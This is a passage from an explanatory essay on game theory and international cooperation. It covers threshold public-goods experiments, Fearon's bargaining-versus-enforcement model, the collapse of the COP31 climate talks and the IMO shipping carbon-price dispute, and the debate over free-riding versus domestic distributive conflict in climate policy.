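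**Disease eradication** is different because it is a weakest-link good. One country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the rest, so all of them have to go on vaccinating. The lake that was safe to drink only with two plants had the same structure. Nobody can free-ride on such a good, because a country that holds back deprives itself as well. As the group grows, though, each country can be less confident that all the others will act. Suppose ten countries must all act and each needs to be 60 percent sure of success, as on the lake. If each country is 95 percent likely to act, independently of the others, the chance that the other nine all act is 63 percent, just above the threshold. With twenty countries the chance falls to 38 percent, and a sensible government would stay out even though each of the others is very likely to act.

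The weakest link may also be a country that wants to take part but cannot. According to Anomaly, Barrett responds that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to care whether other states are stable and capable. Barrett also observed in the task force's volume that the economic case for eradicating polio depends on whether countries can eventually stop vaccinating, which might prove impossible for technical reasons.

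Asteroid defence needs only one country with a good enough rocket. If that country's own benefit exceeds the cost, it will probably act, and everyone else gets the protection free. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free-riding to be lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods such as this, and their experiments strongly confirmed it. This is compatible with Barrett's view that best-shot goods seldom need enforcement, because nearly every country can free-ride on an asteroid defence without doing any harm, as long as one country pays. The danger, as in the game of chicken, is that several capable countries each wait for another to act. Anomaly therefore expects such goods to be undersupplied without coordination.

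A ban on weapons tests costs no money, but each government gives up whatever it would have learned from testing. The type of game depends on whether a government would still test if it were certain that nobody else was testing. If it would, to get ahead, the ban is a prisoner's dilemma and needs penalties. If it tests only for fear of falling behind, the ban is an assurance game, and reliable monitoring may be enough. The same uncertainty about motives arises in a race to build AI.

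Barrett's classification has one more type, in which countries only need to do the same thing, as with standards for oil tankers. Enforcement is not a problem there, but enough countries have to join. Barrett (2016) argues in *The Paris Agreement* that because the international system is "very bad at enforcement" and very good at coordination, negotiators should look for parts of the climate problem, such as ocean shipping or electric cars, that they can turn into coordination games. A problem as large as climate change involves several types of goods, so classifying the parts is usually more productive than arguing about the whole.

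### A shared target in the laboratory

A danger threshold can by itself change what a country gains from cutting emissions. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a catastrophe that begins at 2°C of warming and that the world can avoid only if large emitters such as China and the United States cut their emissions. A large emitter that is confident of enough help from others then has a selfish reason to do its part, because its own cuts decide whether the catastrophe happens. Emissions would still add up in the usual way, but the benefit of cutting them would arrive all at once, when the total cuts were large enough.

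In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people behave in such a situation. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. The researchers put people in groups of six and gave each player 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, everyone kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all their remaining money, with a probability of 90 percent in some groups, 50 percent in others and 10 percent in the rest.

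Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 percent, only about half reached it.

An equal share of the target was 20 euros, which left each player with 20. If nobody in a group gave anything, each player had 40 euros at stake. That was worth 4 euros on average with a 90 percent risk of losing it, 20 with a 50 percent risk and 36 with a 10 percent risk. Reaching the target was therefore much better at the highest risk and made no difference on average at 50 percent. Unless they cared a good deal about the advertisement, players facing the lowest risk were right to keep their money, and their failure to reach the target was not a coordination failure. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk clearly had something to gain by acting together.

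Half of those groups may have failed because a player who expected the others to fall short would only lose money by giving. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* notes that such games have several equilibria, including one where nobody contributes. In many others the burden is uneven, since any division that adds up to exactly 120 euros will do. So the players needed reassurance, as in the assurance game, and also had to settle how to share the burden, as the two laboratories did.

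Talking seems to help with both. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar game in which players twice proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions. The proposals and pledges were not binding, but nine groups out of ten reached a known target of 120 dollars. The game also replaced the 90 percent risk of losing everything with a certain loss of 90 percent, so the pledges may not fully explain the result.

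Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues that isolates the effect better. For the first three rounds, the software made three players in each group pay the maximum and let the other three pay nothing. The players who had kept their money went on giving much less than the others. When players could announce what they intended to give, many more groups avoided the loss, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

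### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The players in these experiments knew how much was enough, but governments do not know this about the climate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this uncertainty matters. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each version of the game.

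Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and stood for ordinary emissions cuts. The other ten cost 1 euro each and stood for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten students. If the group fell short of a threshold, each student lost money. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

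In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was 15 euros. In a second version, the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. In a third, the loss was 15 euros but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In a fourth, both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after the players had contributed.

| What the players did not know | Average group proposal, chips | Average contribution per group, chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
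|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold that triggered it cut contributions in half, even though the players proposed higher totals. Only four of the twenty groups with an unknown threshold contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and all four still suffered it after the wheel was spun.

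The payoffs explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a player in a group that is exactly on target saves 1 euro by holding back an expensive chip but loses 15.05 euros, so no rational player would do it. When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, plus the usual 5 cents. So *b* is 0.20, *c* is 1 and *nb* is 2, and the players again face a prisoner's dilemma.

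By the same calculation, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, so scientists would have to narrow it at least that far. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a follow-up with the same payoffs, published in 2014 and summarised by Hurlstone and colleagues. No group avoided the loss when the range was 30 or 20 chips wide, but 40 percent did when it was 10 chips wide, from 145 to 155. The results changed between 20 and 10 chips, where the calculated threshold lies. This is good evidence that the incentives were responsible and not simply the players' confusion about probabilities.

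Self-interest doesn't fully explain how the players behaved. Purely self-interested players facing an unknown threshold would have given nothing, but only 30 percent did so when the threshold was the sole uncertainty, and 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the most they could buy at the lower price. People will apparently do the inexpensive part of a joint task without any assurance, but not the rest.

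Hurlstone and colleagues found a weaker effect of threshold uncertainty when groups played over ten rounds. Their players had an average 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss when the threshold was known and a 42 percent chance when it could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars. Groups facing the unknown threshold gave about 101 dollars, far more than the 11 or so that self-interest would justify. The number of rounds may not be the only reason for the contrast, since Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments differ in other ways. One difference is the range of possible thresholds. If the threshold might be zero, every dollar reduces the risk, whereas in Magdeburg the first 100 chips did nothing to reduce it.

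Other groups were told halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to 84–156 dollars made no difference. Narrowing it to 108–132 dollars raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61 percent, but with ten groups in each version, the increase was not statistically significant.

Students playing for a few euros are poor stand-ins for governments. In both experiments the players were identical, and none faced pressure from a domestic industry such as coal. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Still, they undermine the common hope that countries will cooperate once they are frightened enough. The players who did not know how large the loss would be had plenty to fear and cooperated almost perfectly, but unlike the others, they knew how much the group had to contribute to prevent the loss.

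### Questions that reveal the game

Governments rarely publish what they stand to gain or lose, but an analyst can learn a good deal by asking whether each party would do its part if all the others did theirs, and whether it would act if none of them did.

| | It would act alone | It would not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| **It would act if all the others did** | No coordination problem | Assurance game |
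| **It would not act if all the others did** | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma, if all would gain from joint action |

The household considering an induction cooktop belongs in the top left cell, and the country with a coal power station it has already paid for belongs in the bottom right.

If all the parties would join, the next question is whether they want the same arrangement. When several arrangements would work but the parties rank them differently, they have to bargain over the gains, and more inspectors will not speed that up. If they have no preference, somebody only needs to announce a choice. It also matters whether the parties know how much effort is enough. Those who would gladly meet a known target may not even try when the target is unknown, as happened with the students in Magdeburg.

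Parties' statements about themselves are weak evidence, because in a prisoner's dilemma each party gains by sounding cooperative. Whether they have kept past pledges is better evidence. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 98 percent of the players who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged. A long history of pledges that nobody keeps therefore suggests a prisoner's dilemma, although a government may also break its word because it cannot get a law through parliament.

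The parties may have different incentives. A low-lying island might cut its emissions if everyone else did, while an oil exporter might refuse even then. An agreement that assures the island that others will cut would not change the exporter's incentives, so the two need different terms.

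## Finding why parties that would all gain still fail to agree

The two countries on the lake had to build sewage plants and agree on how to measure the water, and each task was a separate game. Real negotiators usually face both kinds of task over the same agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that governments must first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and must then keep one another from breaking it. The bargaining resembles the battle of the sexes, while keeping the agreement resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An analyst therefore has to find out where the parties are stuck, as well as which game they are in. There are five common obstacles, each with its own sign.

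### Disagreement over shares

When shares are the obstacle, each party proposes terms that would work and that it would sign, but the parties disagree over how to divide the burdens and benefits. An even stronger sign is that a party changes its position when offered money or a concession on another subject. Fearon cites Michael Webb's conclusion that governments trying to coordinate their economic policies argued mainly about how to distribute the burden, not about whether others would cheat.

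Such quarrels last, even though both sides lose something each year without a deal, because a better share can be worth waiting for. Suppose two countries can produce 10 a year by cooperating, and the proposed deal gives one of them 7 and the other 3 for *T* years. The country offered 3 can sign at once and collect 3*T*. It can also refuse for a year and receive nothing that year, hoping that the other side will agree to swap shares. If the chance of that is *p*, then for the remaining *T* − 1 years the country gets 7 a year with probability *p* and otherwise accepts 3. Refusing is therefore worth (*T* − 1)(3 + 4*p*) on average, which is more than 3*T* when 4*p*(*T* − 1) is greater than 3.

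For refusal to be worthwhile, *p* must be above 75 percent if the deal lasts two years, but only above 7.5 percent if it lasts eleven.

The other country can reason in the same way about giving up its 7, so both may wait. After one lost year, ten years of benefits remain and the chance needed to justify waiting has risen only to 8.3 percent. After five lost years it is 15 percent, and the two countries have lost a combined 50.

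A long future has the opposite effect once they have signed. Suppose the country whose share is 3 can cheat and take 8 for one year, after which the other side finds out and stops cooperating for good.

| Length of the deal | Total from keeping to a share of 3 | Total from cheating at the start | Chance of the other side giving way that makes refusal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 8 | Above 75% |
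| 11 years | 33 | 8 | Above 7.5% |

The short deal is easy to reach and hard to keep, and the long one is easy to keep and hard to reach. This is Fearon's main argument. Earlier writers on cooperation had stressed only the helpful half of it, that governments which expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. The example also illustrates Fearon's point that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. An even split would bring each country 10 over two years, which is more than it could get by cheating at the start. (The table ignores the temptation to cheat just before a fixed end date. Fearon thinks this matters little, because it largely disappears when the parties aren't certain of the date.)

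Fearon's own model replaces the fixed length with the rate at which governments discount the future. In one illustration, winning the dispute is worth 20 percent more than losing it, and governments value each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. A discount rate of 5 percent would lower that chance to 39 percent by the same formula.

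The model's weakest assumption is that only two deals are possible. Negotiators can usually settle on something in between, and Fearon acknowledges that standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when negotiators can make any offer and know what the other side would accept. A long future therefore causes delay mainly when something hinders compromise. For example, a government may have struggled so much to unite its ministries behind one offer that it cannot easily produce another, or it may not know how little the other side would accept.

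### Private information about what each would accept

A country has a reason to overstate the least it would accept. Its rivals know this, so they discount what it says even when it is telling the truth. The sign of this obstacle is a long period of fixed positions and announced red lines, after which one side accepts terms it had already refused.

A country can show how little it needs a deal by holding out, which is more convincing than saying so. In a second version of Fearon's model, each country knows what it loses by going without an agreement but not what the other loses. Countries that lose little hold out longer and tend to get their way, because a country that badly needed the deal would lose too much by waiting as long. In trade talks, a government might refuse an offer on agriculture for months to show that opening its market would really hurt. The delay is wasteful, and independent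 estimates of how much a deal would hurt each side may shorten it by making bluffs harder to sustain.

### Promises that nobody believes

Sometimes a party rejects terms that it would gladly accept if it were sure they would last. It asks for payment in advance or for guarantees, and better terms on paper do not change its mind. This is a commitment problem, in which the other side cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it.

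Parties that would all gain from a deal usually fail to agree because they expect their relative strength to change. A country that will be much stronger in ten years can promise not to use its strength to reopen the deal, but it will then have a strong reason to break that promise. The political scientist Tingley shows that the more the other country cares about later years, the more reason it has to choose a damaging conflict now over a bargain that will get worse for it. Powell (2006) argues that prizes that cannot be divided raise the same problem of keeping promises. Two countries that both claim a holy site could toss a coin for it to avoid a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

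Analysts can find this obstacle where it does not exist. Some scholars had blamed failed trade talks on each side's fear that the other would grow faster and later use its wealth to threaten it. Fearon found little evidence of such fears in their cases. The governments were worried about the prosperity of their own industries and were bargaining over shares of the gains, so guarantees against future threats would not have helped.

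### Conduct that nobody can check

If parties cannot tell whether others are keeping an agreement, they have little reason to negotiate its details. The sign of this problem is therefore often a lack of serious bargaining. Fearon expects governments in this position to discuss methods of inspection, sign vague statements, or not negotiate at all. Serious haggling over terms suggests that they think they could detect and punish cheating.

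The eleven-year deal above depends on how quickly cheating is detected. A country that cheats from the start collects 8 a year until the other side notices. If that takes four years, it collects 32, slightly less than the 33 it would earn honestly. If it takes five years, it collects 40, and the deal collapses. Better monitoring can make possible an agreement that neither side would previously have bothered to discuss, as reconnaissance satellites did for arms control.

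This also biases the historical record. Fearon points out that scholars usually choose cases by looking for serious negotiations, which leaves out subjects where governments saw no hope of enforcing an agreement. The scholars' finding that governments seldom worry about cheating may hold for the treaties they studied but not for problems that never led to one.

### Decision rules that let a few block the rest

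The last obstacle is the decision procedure. The sign of this problem is that a large majority has settled on a text but a few members can stop it. Suppose 200 countries must all accept a text, and each is independently 99 percent likely to do so. The chance that all of them accept is only 13 percent, whereas a simple majority would be practically certain. Countries tend to negotiate in blocs, so the real odds are better, but a single determined bloc can still stop a text.

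Consensus also affects how members bargain. A country whose signature is indispensable can demand more in return for it, so the rule makes disputes over shares worse. But it also protects members that a decision would harm, and countries are more likely to carry out what they have accepted. Two negotiations that broke down within a fortnight of each other in late 2026, only one of which required consensus, show how much the rule matters.

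### COP31 and the missing words

COP31, the 2026 round of the annual UN climate talks, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November, two days late and without its main political text. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, had proposed an "Antalya Pact" as the cover decision, a statement of the meeting's political results. According to *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026), the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and set aims for 2035 of meeting 35 percent of final energy demand with electricity and capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The draft did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels, although governments had accepted those words in Dubai in 2023.

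According to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), at least 32 countries rejected the draft, including the UK, EU members and some of the countries most exposed to climate change. Who was to blame is disputed.

On one account, oil exporters blocked the deal. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the main division to members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, led by Saudi Arabia and joined by Russia. They refused to mention fossil fuels in the cover decision or to describe the electricity target as "clean". Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #7*, collects statements that support this. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, recalled Saudi Arabia saying that "these words must be out". Ireland's climate minister, whose country held the EU's rotating presidency, said that the EU had offered merely to acknowledge that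 some countries were already moving away from fossil fuels, and that the Turkish and Australian presidency would not accept even that.

On the other account, the EU blocked a text that most developing countries could have accepted. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, say that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text named the transition. They write for Third World Network, which reports on the talks from the side of developing countries. Many developing countries said in the closing session that they would adopt the pact even though it offered them little money and, in their view, already favoured the EU's priorities. OPEC's secretary general said that oil producers had also been willing to accept it. Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources for what happened in private.

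The accounts also differ on numbers. The European Parliament's briefing says more than 130 countries refused the final text. Chatterjee and Kung attribute the figure of 130 to the EU, which claimed that many countries wanted a plan for leaving fossil fuels, and they name groups with more than 100 developing countries that did not support it. A Reuters report that Goodfellow quotes links the figure to a proposal, made before the final draft, to name fossil fuels and remove carbon capture. So the 130 were probably the claimed supporters of that proposal, and 32 is the safer minimum for countries that rejected the final text.

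There is less conflict over the main events than the language suggests. The oil exporters refused a text that named fossil fuels, and the EU and its allies refused one that did not. Under consensus, either refusal was enough to block agreement. The presidency proposed the version that the exporters could accept, so the EU had to say no in public.

Bowen blamed the consensus rule. The New Indian Express' *Bad COP, worse COP* (2026) quotes him as saying that the talks had been "consensus only" from the beginning and that "you also need consensus to change consensus". The climate convention's rules of procedure are still a draft because its members have never agreed on a voting rule. In Antalya they again failed to agree on how to take decisions, and put the subject off to their next session. Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026) reports that Panama had demanded simple majority votes whenever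 consensus proved impossible, and had promised to object to any decision that left the rules as they were, which under consensus would block it. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) reports that the changes the UN's climate office announced on 3 December do not alter the consensus rule.

A majority vote might not have produced what Panama wanted. If only about 32 countries objected to the final draft, a simple majority could have adopted it without any mention of fossil fuels. But if 130 really backed the rival proposal, a majority could have adopted that instead. The outcome would have depended largely on which text the presidency put to the vote. Under consensus, the Marshall Islands, a group of low-lying atolls, had the same power to refuse as Saudi Arabia and used it.

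Governments also disagreed over shares. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries complained about slow progress on climate finance and indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to a warmer climate. Governments hardly argued about verification, because the pact's aims were collective and no single country could have broken them.

It is less clear that every party would have gained from some version of the pact. The parties lost little by going without it. Cover decisions supplement the formal negotiations, which did produce several other decisions, and about 80 countries signed up to the electricity target separately. The Marshall Islands' lead negotiator said she would sleep well for not having signed. The economist Frank Jotzo argued after the collapse that fossil-fuel powers will not agree to devalue their own resources and that rich countries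 will not provide enough finance. If that is right, no text existed that every party would have preferred to having no pact. In that case, the consensus rule exposed a conflict of interest, and it would be a mistake to call the outcome a coordination failure.

### Carbon pricing for ships

Ships produce nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates them, can put a measure to a vote, so a few opponents should find it harder to block it there.

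In April 2025 its members approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that ships would have to reduce the emissions from each unit of energy in their fuel to meet two limits, one stricter than the other, which would both tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed either limit would buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which limits it had missed, and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

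Members met in October 2025 to decide whether to adopt the draft formally. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, and Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year, as ABC News reported in *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

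The extra year settled little. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, found the framework largely intact in September, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. At the next round, delegates failed to agree on a text, and some newly objected that the part of the shipping treaty they were amending does not permit compulsory payments. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the IMO then reassigned 4 December, the day it had reserved for the adoption vote, to ordinary committee business, and no vote took place that day.

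Members approved the outline of a weaker text instead. It replaces the two limits with a single one that later splits into two again, and it leaves the numbers blank. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean-up projects that might earn them a return, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, adds that negotiators will work on this new text in April 2027 and will not go back to the framework they had already approved.

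Majority voting did not rescue the framework, partly because its opponents could use a vote to delay it. Postponing the decision took only a simple majority, while adopting the framework requires two-thirds of the treaty members voting. In October 2025, 57 voted for the delay and 49 against, so the 49 made up 46 percent of the yes and no votes. Some of the 57 may have wanted more time rather than an end to the framework, but its supporters were clearly well short of two-thirds that day. Most countries still backed its basic design in December 2026, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but they may still be fewer than the two-thirds needed to adopt it.

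A voting rule also does not protect countries from retaliation for how they vote. If a small country would gain a little from cleaner shipping but lose a lot from American sanctions, it does best to vote for delay, whatever it thinks of the framework. The vote totals do not show how many countries changed sides for this reason, but the swing happened within six months, after the threats.

The IMO's leaders also did not want to win narrowly. Arsenio Dominguez, its secretary-general, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the guidelines, carry out the rules and set up verification. He has a point, because the IMO has no ships or police and relies on governments to apply what it adopts, so outvoted members can do a good deal of damage afterwards. The World Resources Institute's ocean director saw more danger in the search for consensus, in which countries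 might bargain away what they had agreed the year before. Dominguez's case would be stronger if the concessions had won the opponents' support, but Carbon Brief reports that even the weaker text is not guaranteed the votes it needs.

Disagreement over shares explains much of the rest. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions and already regarded the framework as a compromise. The fund would send money to countries like theirs, while the investment option, proposed by a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq, would let shipping companies keep the money in profitable projects. Large ships last about 25 years, so the terms will shape the fleet for decades, which in Fearon's model is a reason to hold out for better ones. Members' promises have also become less credible. Members backed away from the framework within six months of approving it, so shipowners have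 little reason to order vessels based on whatever members approve next.

Private information makes it hard to tell how far the opponents would compromise. Saudi Arabia has proposed an alternative way of complying, which suggests that it may accept a rule on some terms. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that Washington rejects any global carbon levy and wants a voluntary reward scheme, which suggests that it may not accept a compulsory charge on any terms. If so, more concessions on the design will not win its support, and the supporters would do better to work out whether they can reach two-thirds without it. If the opponents accept a text in April that is built largely around their own demands, they were bargaining over terms. If they arrive with new objections, they probably prefer to have no rule. Tonga already fears that the remaining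 differences cannot be resolved.

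## Checking whether the obstacle is domestic losers rather than free riders

Governments' positions in the disputes in Antalya and at the IMO may simply reflect who has power at home. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the main struggle in climate policy is a distributive conflict inside each country, and that free-riding between countries explains little. If they are right, a treaty with inspectors and fines would not address the main obstacle.

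They reason that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would base their policies on what other countries did, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. From statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, they conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not such a treaty is in force.

One of their cases, summarised in BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*, is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. Before the treaty was signed, the US Senate voted overwhelmingly against the idea because it would not bind developing countries as it bound rich ones. President George W. Bush ended American support in 2001, after relentless lobbying by the oil industry. Other countries' commitments nevertheless increased. If those commitments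 had depended on participation by the US, then the largest emitter, they should have stopped increasing.

The case is less clear than that. The Senate's stated reason was a complaint about free riders, although senators protecting an industry could have given the same reason. The countries that stayed were still bound by the treaty, so their conduct is evidence that countries will act without American cooperation, but not that they will act without a treaty. It also doesn't show how much more they would have done if the United States had stayed.

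Aklin and Mildenberger also claim, more cautiously, that free-riding and domestic conflict often produce the same observable behaviour. This is a good reason to doubt much of the evidence for free-riding, but it equally weakens the evidence for domestic conflict.

### Owners with something to lose

Suppose that closing a country's coal mines would give 50 million people cleaner air worth $20 a year each, and would cost 30,000 owners and workers $20,000 a year each. The country would gain $1 billion a year and lose $600 million, leaving it $400 million better off. But hardly anyone will campaign for $20, while the owners and workers will fight for their livelihoods. As Olson would have expected, the smaller group may succeed in keeping the mines open.

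Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, build a theory of conflicts like this by dividing asset owners into two groups. Some hold assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and beef farms, and others hold assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets, and those policies reduce the value of the other group's. "Assets" includes labour, so a coal miner who cannot easily retrain belongs to the first group. Many investors hold both kinds of asset and can sell whichever is losing value.

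Owners of valuable assets have money for lobbying, and politicians are reluctant to damage an important industry even when it doesn't lobby. The theory therefore predicts that a climate policy that shrinks the oil industry will also weaken opposition to the next climate policy, and that delay will strengthen that opposition. Colgan and colleagues expect the conflict to become "existential", because either side could lose all its assets, as a coal town or a low-lying island might.

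Their most useful distinction is between free-riding and obstruction. A free rider is pleased when other countries cut emissions, whereas an obstructor wants nobody to cut. Saudi Arabia worked hard to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have no reason to do this, but a country whose main export would lose value does. Saudi Arabia's refusal at COP31 to let the text mention fossil fuels fits the same pattern, as does some lobbying within countries. Colgan and colleagues estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying.

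These studies show convincingly that domestic losers obstruct agreements and that models of free-riding tend to miss this. They do not measure how much of the world's inaction such obstruction explains, and a country without much oil or coal can still prefer to let other countries pay for cutting emissions.

### What free-riding does and does not predict

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, argue that standard models of collective action predict neither that governments will match one another's policies nor that they will do nothing without a treaty. If so, Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence cannot count against those models.

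An example with three countries shows why. Suppose that cutting *a* units of emissions costs a country *a*²/2, so the next unit costs about *a*. A unit cut anywhere is worth 5 to country A, 4 to B and 3 to C. A country acting alone cuts until the next unit would cost more than it is worth to that country, so A stops at 5, B at 4 and C at 3. But each unit is worth 12 to the three countries together, so they would do best as a group if each cut 12.

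| | Cut without a treaty | Net gain without a treaty | Cut under the best treaty | Net gain under the best treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 47.5 | 12 | 108 |
| **B** | 4 | 40 | 12 | 72 |
| **C** | 3 | 31.5 | 12 | 36 |

All three act without a treaty, but by different amounts. None of them responds to the others. A's best choice, for example, is to cut 5 whatever B and C do. Yet free-riding still keeps the total at 12 when it should be 36. It would also threaten a treaty, because if A went back to cutting 5 while the others kept cutting 12 each, A would lose 35 in benefits but save 59.5 in costs.

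The sewage plants on the lake were all-or-nothing choices, so free-riding there meant doing nothing. Emissions can be cut by any amount, so a free rider usually makes some cuts, but smaller ones than it would under an agreement.

Many models also assume that further cuts become less valuable as the total grows, in which case a country cuts less when others cut more. Suppose a unit is worth 5 to A until the total reaches 12, and only 2 after that. If B and C together raise their cuts from 7 to 12, A does best to lower its own from 5 to 2. One would expect countries to match each other's efforts in an assurance game, or under a treaty whose members punish cheating by suspending their own cuts.

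Kennard and Schnakenberg's logic is right, and it also applies to Kyoto, since the countries that went ahead without the United States may have been making the cuts that served their own interests. But if free-rider theory is compatible with countries acting without a treaty and ignoring what others do, it is hard to refute with this kind of evidence. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence for the theory is still missing. The complaint is fair, because showing that a test was uninformative doesn't show that free-riding is the main obstacle.

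A better test would use something that only one account predicts. In the example, the country that gains most from each unit cuts the most. Large countries keep more of the benefit of their own cuts, so if free riding is the obstacle, they should cut more, other things being equal. Houskeeper's *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation* reports that national costs and benefits, combined with a country's size, strongly predict changes in emissions. That supports the free-riding account, though the result depends on Houskeeper's estimate of what emissions would otherwise have been. Carbon prices fit the account less well, since the United States has no national carbon price, while Sweden, a much smaller country, has one of the world's highest carbon taxes.

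### Whether governments respond to one another

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) tested the prediction that countries do less when others do more, and found the opposite. The first test used climate laws passed by 199 countries and the EU between 1990 and 2024. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass at least one the following year. On average, countries passed at least one in about a third of years. Two indexes of policy strictness, covering 40 and 50 jurisdictions, showed the same pattern.

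These are correlations, as Melnick acknowledges. In any given year, nearly every country faces the same number of laws passed elsewhere, so the test mostly compares one year with another. A climate summit or a fall in the price of solar panels could prompt many countries to pass laws within a few years of each other, without any of them responding to the others' laws. Melnick allows for steady trends in each country, but that does not remove the effect of sudden shocks. The data also include laws about adapting to climate change, which give countries little reason to free-ride because the benefits stay mostly at home.

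Melnick's second test used American presidential elections. If countries free-ride, they should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, to make up for expected American inaction, and fewer after Joe Biden's in 2020. The change after 2016 was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 2020, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, from a typical level of around 12 percent. Elections are sudden, which helps separate their effect from slower trends, but the 2020 estimate uses about four years of data on each side, a period that includes the pandemic and the preparations for the 2021 Glasgow climate summit. Melnick found similar results after adjusting for trends in each country, but they are still stronger evidence against free-riding than evidence that Biden's election caused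 the increase.

Melnick's model still includes free-riding. One country acts first and a second watches. The first country's cuts reduce the value of further cuts, which tempts the second to do less. They are also a sign that the first country expects clean energy to be profitable, which encourages the second to do more. The second effect is larger when countries' optimism about the returns outweighs the risk of investing. In the three-country example, suppose A learns from B's experience that each unit A cuts will also save it 3 on electricity. A then raises its cut from 5 to 8, while still ignoring the benefits to B and C.

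The learning explanation is plausible, but one piece of evidence for it fits the domestic account just as well. Melnick finds stricter policies in countries where more of the public sees climate change as a priority, which we would also expect if policy depended on domestic politics.

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, in 2025, provides a rougher test. According to USC Dornsife, the UK, Japan and Australia then submitted their most ambitious targets yet, and Norway promised to cut emissions by at least 70 percent from 1990 levels by 2035. Many oil producers missed the deadline for new pledges. Civil Beat's *Trump's words aren't stopping China, Brazil and other countries from setting higher* (2025) notes that Qatar had not updated its pledge since 2021. It also notes that motives are hard to separate, because war and economic stress also affect what countries promise.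 The division between oil producers and the rest fits the theory of assets better than the idea that countries were simply waiting for Washington. But pledges are easy to make, and while Australia was raising its target, Queensland announced that it would keep coal power stations running into the 2030s and 2040s.

### Whether voters want others to go first

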